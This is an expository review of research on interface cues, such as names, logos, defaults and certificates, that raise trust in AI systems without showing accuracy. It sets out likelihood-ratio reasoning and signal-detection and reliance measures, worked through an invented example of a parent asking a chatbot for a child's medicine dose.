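# Interface cues that raise trust in an AI system without showing that it is accurate

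## What counts as a cue that adds no evidence

An interface cue is a feature of how an AI system presents itself that a user may take as a sign of the system's quality. A name, a voice, confident wording, a list of references, an expert label, a company logo or the option to adjust an output before accepting it can each serve as one. Some of these features are associated with accuracy, but others appear as often on bad systems as on good ones, and as often beside wrong answers as beside right ones, so they give users no evidence that the system is right. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have run many experiments on whether people rely on a system more because of such features, and the results are mixed. Interpreting them requires a definition of a cue that adds no evidence, which is harder to state than it may seem.

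### Trust, reliance, reliability and warrant

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how many millilitres of liquid paracetamol to give a small child, and it replies with a number.

Reliability is how often the chatbot gets questions of this kind right. If a pharmacist checked a hundred of its answers about children's doses and found eighty correct, its reliability on that task would be 80 per cent, whatever it might be on history questions. Trust is the parent's attitude to the chatbot, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the parent does, in this case asking the chatbot for a dose and measuring out the amount it gives. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives a similar example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. Warrant is the parent's grounds for relying on the chatbot, which depend on evidence that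 it is right.

How much people trust a system does not reliably predict whether they rely on it. The parent may trust the chatbot and still ring the pharmacy because a mistake would be terrible, or may distrust it and use its number because the pharmacy has closed. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) summarises older research on automation, which found that trust guides reliance only loosely because workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect it. A rise on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about behaviour. Parents can also overrely on the chatbot by following a wrong dose, or underrely on it by rejecting a correct one. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes misplaced trust as a mismatch between what people do when they trust and how trustworthy the system is.

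*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives the most exact account in this literature of when trust is warranted. It defines trust in an AI model as perceiving the model as trustworthy with respect to some contract, meaning a particular expectation, and accepting vulnerability to what it does. A parent asking a chatbot about a child's medicine may trust it to give correct doses but doubt that it keeps the child's details private. A parent who already knows the dose risks nothing by asking, and so is not vulnerable. The paper concludes that an experiment which merely asks people whether they trust a model on some trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

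On this account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and Miller propose that experimenters test this by measuring trust, handicapping or improving the model, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted. Suppose someone swaps a parent's chatbot for a much worse one behind the same screen. Her trust would fall as the errors came in if it was based on the chatbot's record of correct answers, but not if it was based on the look of the screen.

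Their example of unwarranted trust is trust that comes from a well-made interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better interfaces, so the two often occur together, but the interface does not make the predictions more accurate. They cite 2018 work by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy. Under the definition, a good system can also attract unwarranted trust, in which case the user avoids harm only by luck.

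On this view, warranted trust has two sources. Intrinsic trust arises when users understand how the model reached its answer and the reasoning matches their own idea of good reasoning. A parent might trust a dose calculated from the child's weight in this way, but only if the parent knows that doses depend on weight. Extrinsic trust rests on how the model has behaved in tests or in use, or on the word of an expert who has examined it, much as people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. This trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it, so a published score on adult prescriptions would give the parent little reason to trust the child's dose.

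(The word "reliance" has a second sense in this literature. Jacovi and Miller follow the philosopher Annette Baier in keeping it for objects we credit with no intentions, such as a stool that we expect to bear our weight. In experiments it nearly always means the behaviour, and that is the useful sense for judging interfaces.)

### How people turn cues into judgements

Users of an AI system see its interface but cannot see its reliability. Liao and Sundar build their model of trust, MATCH, on this gap. They say trust ought to depend on the model's ability, the benevolence of the purpose behind it, and the integrity of the process by which it works. They distinguish these attributes from trustworthiness cues, which they define as any information in a system that can contribute to a user's judgement of trust. This definition is deliberately wide and covers both a published accuracy figure and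 the colour scheme.

A cue can lead to a judgement by two routes. In systematic processing, the user examines the information and reasons about it. In heuristic processing, the cue triggers a rule of thumb and the user judges by that rule. A chatbot badge that reads "approved by paediatricians" may trigger the authority heuristic, the rule that experts can be trusted, and lead a tired parent to give a medicine without asking what the paediatricians approved. Liao and Sundar list others: the machine heuristic (machines are more reliable than people), the explainability heuristic (a system that can explain itself must be capable) and a numeric heuristic (an explanation full of numbers suggests an intelligent algorithm). People rely on such rules when they lack the ability or motivation to look closely, so the same screen can mislead a tired parent but not a paediatric nurse.

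The idea comes from research on websites, where people had the same trouble. In a survey of 2,500 people by B. J. Fogg, which Liao and Sundar cite, participants mentioned a site's "design look" most often as a basis for trusting it. The survey shows what people notice and report, but not how much a site's look affects their behaviour.

Rules of thumb are not inherently foolish, and MATCH does not treat them that way. Liao and Sundar count a cue as warranted if its creators use it truthfully, if it reflects the model's actual attributes, and if it leads the intended users to trust the model as much as its quality justifies. The last condition makes warrant depend on the audience. For instance, people tend to think better of an AI system that agrees with them. This rule is tolerable for an expert such as a nurse, whose own estimate is usually right, but a parent learns very little about a chatbot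 from seeing it match her guess.

"Prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues", which are features that shape trust without reflecting any attribute of the model, come closest to cues that add no evidence. Designers cannot always remove them, because every interface needs some visual design. Suggested remedies include reminding users that the design comes from a template.

### The likelihood-ratio test

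Relevance comes in degrees, and "reflects the model's attributes" does not say how much. Probability theory gives a sharper test. A cue is evidence that an answer is right to the extent that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and the measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

A cue is evidence-free if it is equally likely to appear whether the answer is right or wrong, so that P(cue | right) = P(cue | wrong). By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right after seeing the cue equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong). For an evidence-free cue this ratio is 1, so the cue should not change the user's estimate.

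Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of every 100 dosing questions right, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before a parent looks at anything else. If the interface shows a cartoon nurse beside six in ten answers, picked at random, the nurse will appear on average beside 48 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 60 answers with a nurse, 48 are right, which is still 80 per cent.

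Suppose instead that the cue is a link to the official leaflet for the medicine, and that it appears under 60 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. The link is three times as likely to appear under a right answer as under a wrong one, so the odds that the answer is right rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and the parent should be about 92 per cent sure of it.

| Cue | Right answers showing it | Wrong answers showing it | Chance of being right if the cue is there | Chance of being right if it is missing |
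|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon nurse (ratio 1) | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Leaflet link (ratio 3) | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92% | 67% |

As the last column shows, the absence of an informative cue is also informative. A parent who sees no leaflet link should be more careful, but a missing cartoon is no reason for extra care.

The ratio can also be below 1, in which case the cue is a reason to trust the answer less. The phrase "I think" is such a cue if a system produces it more often with its wrong answers. A ratio above 1 doesn't justify every increase in trust. If the ratio is 1.1, the parent's estimate should rise from 80 to about 81.5 per cent. If it rises to 92, nearly all of her added confidence lacks support. For practical purposes, a weak cue that raises trust this much belongs with the cues that add no evidence, though strictly it adds a little.

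### Where the test needs care

A cue's likelihood ratio depends on the population of systems and answers in which it appears. The same feature can have a ratio of 1 in one setting and 3 in another, which matters when interpreting experiments.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with randomly assigned versions of one chatbot. Some versions had a human emoji and a local equivalent of the name Alex, and others had a robot emoji. Tone, reply speed and warmth also varied. Every version ran on the same model, so the name gave participants no evidence about which model they were using. Randomisation guarantees a likelihood ratio of 1 for surface features such as a name, but not for instructions to be warmer or more talkative, because these can change the answers themselves.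 An experimenter who wants to call warmth evidence-free has to check that accuracy did not change.

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns names and screens at random. If careful developers also tend to pay for good design, polished screens are more common on good chatbots and count as evidence under the likelihood-ratio test. Yet Jacovi and Miller give this case as an example of unwarranted trust. The tests disagree because the likelihood ratio depends only on whether the cue and quality occur together, for whatever reason, while the causal test also requires that the quality cause the trust. A ratio above 1 is therefore necessary for a cue to support warranted trust, but not sufficient.

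The likelihood ratio is the better guide to what a user should believe today, but it doesn't show how long that will last, which the causal test is better at predicting. Polish is a sign of quality only while the makers of poor chatbots don't pay for it. Once they notice that parents trust a polished screen, they have a reason to buy one, and the ratio falls towards 1 even though nothing on the screen has changed. A randomised study shows that polish raises a participant's trust when it carries no evidence. Writers on the subject sometimes conclude from this that trusting polish is a bad rule in the market where she learned it, but the study doesn't show that, and the rule may have served her tolerably well there.

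A cue's cost can help keep its ratio high. Liao and Sundar draw on signalling theory in evolutionary biology, which holds that a signal stays honest when it takes resources that lower-quality senders lack. They urge the industry to prefer "expensive trustworthiness cues", such as audit trails, certification by established review boards, comprehensive documentation and customisation features. The argument is sound for some of these and weaker for others. A signal stays honest because it costs bad senders more than good ones, and a high price alone doesn't ensure that. A certificate that requires the chatbot to pass an independent dosing test costs the maker of a bad chatbot more, because they must first repair it. Customisation costs both makers about the same, so it guards against amateurs and short-lived copycats but gives the parent little evidence about doses. Liao and Sundar also concede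 that expensive cues may shut out small firms, whose chatbots could be good.

A cue that is easy to produce can still be evidence of accuracy if users can easily check it. Anyone can print "see the official leaflet" under an answer. If parents commonly open the link and complain when the leaflet gives a different figure, false links become a liability, and the remaining links are some evidence that the answer is right. If nobody opens them, the link adds no more evidence than a cartoon nurse. Ferrario and Loi (2022) work with an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", on which trusting a system means, roughly, no longer watching over it. A cue that raises this kind of trust will tend to reduce the checking that made the cue reliable.

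### Whether a design choice is a recommendation

A serious objection to calling any deliberate feature evidence-free is that somebody chose it, and that choice may itself be evidence. When a chatbot puts a dose in a bold box above a preselected button marked "use this amount", a parent may reasonably take the box as a sign that people who know the product have confidence in the number.

The best evidence for this reading comes from defaults, the options that take effect unless a person picks another. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and concludes that default effects arise partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. Participants who were willing to be donors themselves were more likely to make donation the default, and participants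 who saw that default inferred that whoever had set it favoured donating.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2019) extends the point to nudges in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*. Nudges are changes in how a choice is laid out that steer people without forbidding any option or changing its price. Critics say that nudges bypass reasoning. Levy replies that most of them work as implicit testimony, and that weighing testimony is reasoning. In one of his examples, 54 per cent of lung specialists ordered a CT scan after reading a patient's details. When specialists were told that a scan was already on order, only 29 per cent cancelled it, although the first result suggests that nearly half would have thought it unnecessary. The researchers attributed this to bias, but Levy thinks the doctors were giving proper weight to a colleague's opinion.

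*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) disputes the general claim. It separates nudging from informing, and notes that putting healthy food at eye level gives people no information about how healthy it is. Whether the position is informative depends on the likelihood ratio in each case. In a canteen where a dietitian arranges the shelves, healthy food is at eye level more often than unhealthy food, so the position is informative, but it may not be in a shop that sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder.

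So the objection holds when the person who made the choice knew something relevant and chose because of it. The lung specialists' colleague had presumably assessed the patient, but the chatbot's designer chose the bold box months before the parent typed her question and knew nothing about the child. The box surrounds every number the chatbot gives, right or wrong, so it is no reason to trust this dose over another. At most, it is evidence that the makers think well of the chatbot in general.

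Even that weaker message depends on whether the makers' interests match the user's. *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence* (McKenzie, Leong and Sher, 2021) describes a game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which one player set defaults for another. When their interests coincided, the first player chose the best default 98 per cent of the time. When their interests conflicted, the figure was 56 per cent, close to random, and the defaults stopped being informative. People also know how to use defaults to steer others. In the paper's own experiments, 146 students were told which of two restaurants they preferred, and 87.7 per cent sent a friend the message that made that restaurant the default. An earlier study had found people no better than chance at this, but its materials were confusing, and performance rose from 38.6 to 61.5 per cent when McKenzie and colleagues simplified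 one of its tasks. A company that earns more when parents keep asking its chatbot questions has interests that partly match theirs and partly conflict, so its design choices fall somewhere between the game's two cases.

This reading also assumes, according to *Nudging to donate organs*, that people regard whoever set the default as an expert on the decision at hand. A software designer is an expert on software, but not necessarily on the user's decision. Users may also infer recommendations too readily. In *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered experiment with 602 Americans that repeated and extended the 2006 work, participants drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes even when there was no default. Because people make such inferences without a default, the fact that they also make them from a default is weak evidence that the default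 carries information.

Levy allows for most of this. He explains voters' preference for candidates at the top of the ballot as a response to an apparent recommendation, but he grants that where officials draw the order by lot, it does not track quality and is not a good reason. The voters reason properly from a bad input. He adds that nudgers can give people bad reasons, just as liars can. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that a nudged person can reason well, and concludes that designers can rely on that good reasoning to lead people towards the designers' own ends. The objection therefore changes how we should judge the user more than how we should judge the cue. A parent who trusts the bold box need not be careless or irrational, but the box should not change her estimate of whether the dose is right.

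### Choosing a system and accepting an answer

Whether the bold box, or any other cue, adds evidence depends on which decision the user is making. A parent decides whether to ask this chatbot at all and whether to use the number it gives. Research on websites similarly separated trust in a site from trust in a single message on it, and Liao and Sundar note that users do not always keep the two apart. Each decision has its own likelihood ratio. For the choice of system, the ratio compares how often the cue appears on good systems and on bad ones. For a single answer, it compares how often the cue appears with right and wrong answers from the same system.

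Suppose half of all dosing chatbots are good and give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are poor and do so 60 per cent of the time. A chatbot picked at random is then right 75 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones carry a certificate, a ratio of 3, then three in four certified chatbots are good, and the expected accuracy of a certified chatbot is 82.5 per cent. Choosing by certificate is sensible, though the gain is smaller than one might expect from a ratio of 3, since even the poor chatbots are right more often than not.

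A certificate can help the parent choose a chatbot, but it adds no evidence about individual answers once she is using it. It appears above every answer, so its ratio for any one answer is exactly 1. If seeing it again makes her surer of tonight's dose than she was when she chose the app, she is counting the same evidence twice. A familiar brand can stand in for a track record when she picks the app, but it too is the same for every answer. Only a feature that varies from answer to answer, such as the wording or the references, can help her pick out the wrong ones.

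Experiments often cover just one of the two decisions. Participants in the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues talked to a randomly assigned chatbot, so the study could not show whether a name and a human face would have led people to choose that chatbot. In studies of single answers, a cue that is the same on every answer can make people readier to accept all of them (a shift in what psychologists call the criterion). If most of the answers happen to be right, this looks like better judgement even though people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity, or d′).

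## How experiments separate more reliance from better reliance

People will accept more of an AI system's correct answers whether they have become more willing to accept its answers in general or better at judging them. Researchers who show participants only correct answers therefore cannot tell the two changes apart. They must also show wrong answers and record whether participants accept them.

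### The basic design

To test a cue such as the cartoon nurse, researchers need to keep the answers the same, assign the cue at random, include both right and wrong answers, and record whether participants accept each answer. They might write forty dosing answers, half of them wrong, and show them all to two groups, with the nurse beside every answer in one group and no picture in the other. Because the text is identical, any difference in acceptance beyond chance comes from the nurse.

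The experiment needs to include many wrong answers from the system. If a participant sees twenty answers from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, she will see about one error, so her acceptance rate for wrong answers can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Researchers usually solve this by deliberately including more errors. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier that was right 86 per cent of the time. The researchers chose sixteen reviews, eight that the classifier had judged correctly and eight that it had judged wrongly.

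Because of this choice, participants used a system that was no better than a coin toss, so their overall accuracy is a poor guide to how people would do with the real classifier. Their acceptance rates are more useful for predicting this, because researchers can measure the rates for right and wrong answers separately and then combine them with whatever accuracy a system has in practice. This assumes that people accept answers at the same rates however often the system errs. The assumption is safer when participants get no feedback, as in the main part of this experiment, than when they can see the errors accumulate.

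### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Much of the research on interfaces does not record acceptance. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies published between 2023 and mid-2025. Of these, 24 measured trust only by asking participants about it, seven combined questions with another method, and two used behaviour alone.

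A parent's overall trust rating for a chatbot, such as six out of seven, doesn't show whether she would follow a wrong dose as readily as a right one. Attitude and behaviour are also only loosely linked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they agreed with its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation.

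People's behaviour can change while their trust ratings stay the same. Schemmer and colleagues showed half their participants which words in a review had most influenced the classifier. When people first judged wrongly and then received correct advice, those who saw the highlighted words switched to it 38.87 per cent of the time, against 29.59 per cent for the others. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

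### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal-detection theory separates good judgement from readiness to accept. Suppose each answer seems to the parent more or less likely to be right. Right answers seem likelier to her on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. She accepts every answer that seems likely enough to pass some threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. Her criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

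Researchers can estimate both from the hit rate H, the share of right answers she accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of wrong answers she accepts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A parent who accepts 84 per cent of right answers and 16 per cent of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. If she accepts half of each, her d′ is 0, because her decisions are unrelated to whether the answers are right. A negative criterion means that she is inclined to accept answers, and a positive one that she is inclined to reject them. The formulas apply to any yes-or-no decision. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when language models choose to act, and *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates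 Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) uses d′ to score how well people judge when to accept an automated ship classifier's advice.

The formulas have no finite value if somebody accepts every right answer, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. Eight acceptances out of eight then count as 8.5 out of 9, or 94 per cent.

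If an evidence-free cue such as the nurse makes every answer seem a little more likely to be right, the two groups move up together and stay the same distance apart. Acceptance changes exactly as it would if the parent had lowered her threshold. The nurse can therefore shift the criterion, but it gives the parent no basis for a higher d′.

Such a cue may still change d′, because it can affect how hard people think. A parent reassured by the nurse may stop checking the dose against the child's weight, which would lower her d′. A picture that she finds suspicious could make her check more often and so raise her d′, but the improvement would come from the checking, because the picture is still uninformative.

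### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that parents accept 70 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones without the nurse, and 82 and 56 per cent with it. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has barely changed, since d′ is 0.78 without the nurse and 0.76 with it, but the criterion has moved from −0.14 to −0.53. Comparing raw percentage-point rises can wrongly suggest a change in judgement, because the same shift along the bell curve adds fewer points to a rate that is already high. Here, acceptance of wrong answers has risen by 16 points and acceptance of right answers by only 12, which makes it look as if the nurse has made parents worse at telling them apart.

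Whether the parents end up with more correct doses depends on two further quantities. Let p be the chatbot's accuracy, and q the chance that a parent gets the dose right after rejecting the chatbot's answer, perhaps by reading the packet. She can end up right by accepting a right answer, by rejecting a right answer and then finding the dose herself, or by rejecting a wrong answer and finding the dose herself. Adding these gives

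final accuracy = p[H + (1 − H)q] + (1 − p)(1 − F)q

If the cue raises H by ΔH and F by ΔF, the change in final accuracy is

p·ΔH·(1 − q) − (1 − p)·ΔF·q

The first term is the gain from right answers that she now accepts and would otherwise have replaced with a mistake. The second is the loss from wrong answers that she now accepts and would otherwise have corrected. With q at 0.5, the invented figures give these results:

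| | Chatbot right 80% of the time | Chatbot right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy without the nurse | 74.0% | 52.0% |
| Final accuracy with the nurse | 77.2% | 49.6% |
| Change | +3.2 points | −2.4 points |

If this experiment had used only the better chatbot, it would have shown that the nurse helped parents give more correct doses. That would have been true, but the nurse gave parents no better grounds for accepting any answer. The nurse made them rely more on the chatbot, which helped when the chatbot was more accurate than they were and hurt when it was less accurate.

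In the example, the chatbot has to be right more than about 57 per cent of the time for the nurse to help, although the parent alone is right only half the time. The parent already accepts the answers that seem most plausible, so the extra ones she accepts because of the nurse are the doubtful ones, which are right less often than the chatbot's answers as a whole. If the cue raised both acceptance rates by the same number of points, the formula would be zero when p equals q, so the nurse would help whenever the chatbot was more accurate than the parent.

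The formula also assumes that q is the same whether the rejected answer was right or wrong. That is reasonable if people who reject an answer start again from scratch, but many experiments offer only two options, such as genuine or fake. Rejecting the advice then means choosing the other option, which is right whenever the advice was wrong and wrong whenever it was right. The change in accuracy becomes p·ΔH − (1 − p)·ΔF, and the same cue produces a gain of 6.4 points or a loss of 4.8. The number of options can therefore double a cue's apparent effect on accuracy.

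*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following right advice did not differ reliably from their effect on following wrong advice (p = 0.387 in one of the comparisons), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

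### Answering first and seeing the advice second

Researchers can't tell whether an AI influenced people just by recording which of its answers they accept. If a parent already thinks the dose is 5 ml and the chatbot says 5 ml, she will use 5 ml, but the chatbot may not have influenced her. To find out, researchers ask participants to answer before they see any advice.

In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants read a review, called it genuine or fake and rated their confidence. They then saw the classifier's verdict and could change their minds. The first judgement, the advice and the final judgement can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the advice matches the first judgement, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They compute two measures from the rest:

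relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the user began wrong, got right advice and switched to it ÷ all cases in which she began wrong and got right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the user began right, got wrong advice and kept her answer ÷ all cases in which she began right and got wrong advice

When there are only two options, RAIR is the hit rate among disagreements and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate, so one can convert the pair into a d′. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counts hits and false alarms only where the person and the AI disagree at first. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw no highlighted words followed 29.59 per cent of right advice and 28.13 per cent of wrong advice, and a d′ computed from these averages is about 0.04. They mostly kept their own answers whatever the classifier said, although Schemmer and colleagues took their RSR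 of 71.87 per cent as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighting, d′ is about 0.23, which is higher but still small.

This design is now standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used it. But it has drawbacks for research on cues. People often consult a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, and people who have just given one may defend it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders in a task about predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, and saw no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and concluded that people who answered first relied on the AI closer to the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at picking the cases in which to follow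 it. If so, asking people to answer first changes their reliance as well as helping to measure it.

Discarding cases where the participant's first answer matches the AI's advice also hides some harm. Suppose a parent wrongly guesses a dose of 10 ml, the chatbot wrongly confirms it, and the picture of a nurse beside the answer persuades her not to ring the pharmacy. RAIR and RSR both exclude her case. The experimenter should also show the cue only with the advice. If a logo is on the screen while participants form their first answers, it may alter those answers, and the groups will then disagree with the AI on different questions.

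Researchers can avoid asking participants for an initial answer by comparing those who receive advice with a separate group that works without AI, as *Beyond AI advice* did for some datasets. Suppose 50 per cent of the unaided group answers a question correctly, and 65 per cent of the advised group does so after correct advice. The advice raised the share of correct answers by 15 points out of a possible 50, so the estimated hit rate is 30 per cent. Participants behave more naturally under this design, but it gives a rate for the group and can't show which individuals changed their minds.

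### Measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance roughly means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but researchers measure it in many ways, and each of the common measures leaves something out. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured final accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 8 underreliance.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
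|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | How often the final answer matches the AI's | Whether the AI was right, and whether the user already agreed |
| Switch fraction | How often a user who disagrees moves to the AI's answer | Whether the AI was right |
| Final accuracy | How often the final answer is right | Whether a gain came from better judgement or from following a good system more |
| Overreliance and underreliance | How often the user follows wrong answers and rejects right ones | What the user would have answered alone |
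| RAIR and RSR | How often the user rightly switches and rightly holds firm | Cases in which the user and the AI agree from the start |

RAIR and RSR also have to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features alone, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise (the 95 per cent interval for the fall in RSR ran from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent), and the two effects were measured against different comparison groups. Still, a shift in criterion would produce this pattern, and reporting only RAIR would make it look like an improvement.

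Combining the two rates into a single score doesn't solve the problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the answer-first design to advice from language models and divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. For the invented parents, this ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.46 when the nurse appears, although their d′ barely changes. The score therefore penalises people for accepting answers more readily, even when doing so leads them to more correct doses.

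Guo and colleagues object to judging people's reliance by whether each answer turned out to be right. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, its errors are impossible to spot, and the parent is right half the time on her own. Her best policy is to accept every answer. A standard measure would count her as overrelying on the 10 per cent that were wrong, although she couldn't have known which they were.

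They propose to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and who judges the probabilities perfectly. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then work out four scores:

- the baseline, R∅, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's own answers;
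- the benchmark, R, which the ideal decision-maker reaches by choosing between the two answers case by case;
- the constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, which the ideal decision-maker reaches if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but may choose the best cases in which to do so;
- the real person's score, B.

Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R∅), measures the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R∅), measures the loss from following it on the wrong cases. Suppose the baseline score R∅ is 80, the benchmark R is 90, the constrained benchmark Rᵐ is 88 and the person's score B is 82. Reliance loss is then 0.2 and discrimination loss is 0.6. Most of the person's shortfall comes from choosing the wrong cases, so a cue that made her accept more or fewer answers overall could recover little of it.

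Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people follow the AI too much. People did follow it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgements. In such an experiment, almost any cue that increases reliance will look helpful.

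The method applies only when a person chooses between her own answer and the AI's. Forecasting studies let people settle on a number in between, so they need other measures, such as how far a person moves towards the advice. Even where the method applies, researchers cannot tell from a large discrimination loss whether the person misjudged the AI or herself. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for it.

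### Showing that a cue makes no difference

Some of the most useful findings about cues are null results, but researchers often state them badly. A non-significant difference may mean that the cue has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Schemmer and colleagues argue that highlighting did more than make people follow the classifier more often, because otherwise RSR would have fallen significantly. It fell by 2.4 points (p = 0.54). Their reported figures imply a 90 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 4. The data therefore cannot rule out a fall in RSR nearly as large as the 9.3-point rise in RAIR, which weakens the argument.

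An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. A result passes if its 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside those limits. The RSR result fails with limits of 5 points either way. The trust ratings in the same experiment differed by 0.05, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so that difference passes if half a point on the seven-point scale is the smallest difference of interest.

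The result of an equivalence test depends on its limits, and if they are wide enough, almost anything counts as equivalent. Researchers can use the accuracy formula to choose them in a principled way. For a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, with q at 0.5, a cue that raises both acceptance rates by one point raises final accuracy by 0.3 points. If a change of one point in accuracy is the smallest that matters, the limits on acceptance should be about 3.3 points either way. With data as variable as the RSR scores in the hotel experiment, which had roughly 100 people per group, researchers would need groups at least four times as large to have any chance of passing the test.

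A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It is the likelihood ratio from the previous section, with an experiment's results in place of the cue:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 means that the results favour neither hypothesis, so the Bayes factor, unlike a non-significant p-value, can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. Carter and colleagues, for example, report a Bayes factor of 4.65 in favour of no difference in d′ between two versions of a synthetic voice, which is "substantial" evidence on the scale they use (3 to 10). Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now be about 82 per cent sure that there is no difference, and someone who strongly expected an effect should be less sure than that.

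The Bayes factor also depends on how likely the alternative hypothesis makes effects of different sizes. If that hypothesis gives a lot of weight to very large effects, a small real effect will fit it poorly, and the Bayes factor may favour no effect. The confidence interval shows more directly whether a cue could still have a small effect.

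## Names, faces and humanlike manner

Many AI systems have a human name, a face or a chatty manner, and people sometimes respond to them as they would to a person. Psychologists call the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things anthropomorphism. A name is about the clearest example of a cue that adds no evidence of accuracy, but it may still change how human a chatbot seems, how much people say they trust it, or what they do with its answers. Researchers have found that these effects differ considerably in size.

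### From a name to reliance

The usual explanation of why a name might matter is that it leads users to think of the chatbot as having a mind. For example, a parent uses a chatbot that is named Alex and writes like a friend. She knows far more about people than about software, so she draws on what she knows about people and begins to treat the chatbot as something that understands her. She infers that it is competent or means well, and so she uses the number it gives her without ringing the pharmacy.

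Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* summarises a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley. He argues that people can understand the world only from a human point of view, so a few human traits, such as eyes or a voice, can be enough to trigger their knowledge of people. Older research on "computers as social actors" is consistent with this theory. Clifford Nass and others found that people preferred computers that flattered them and thought better of a computer labelled as a teammate. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and notes that attempts to reproduce it with computers have had inconsistent results.

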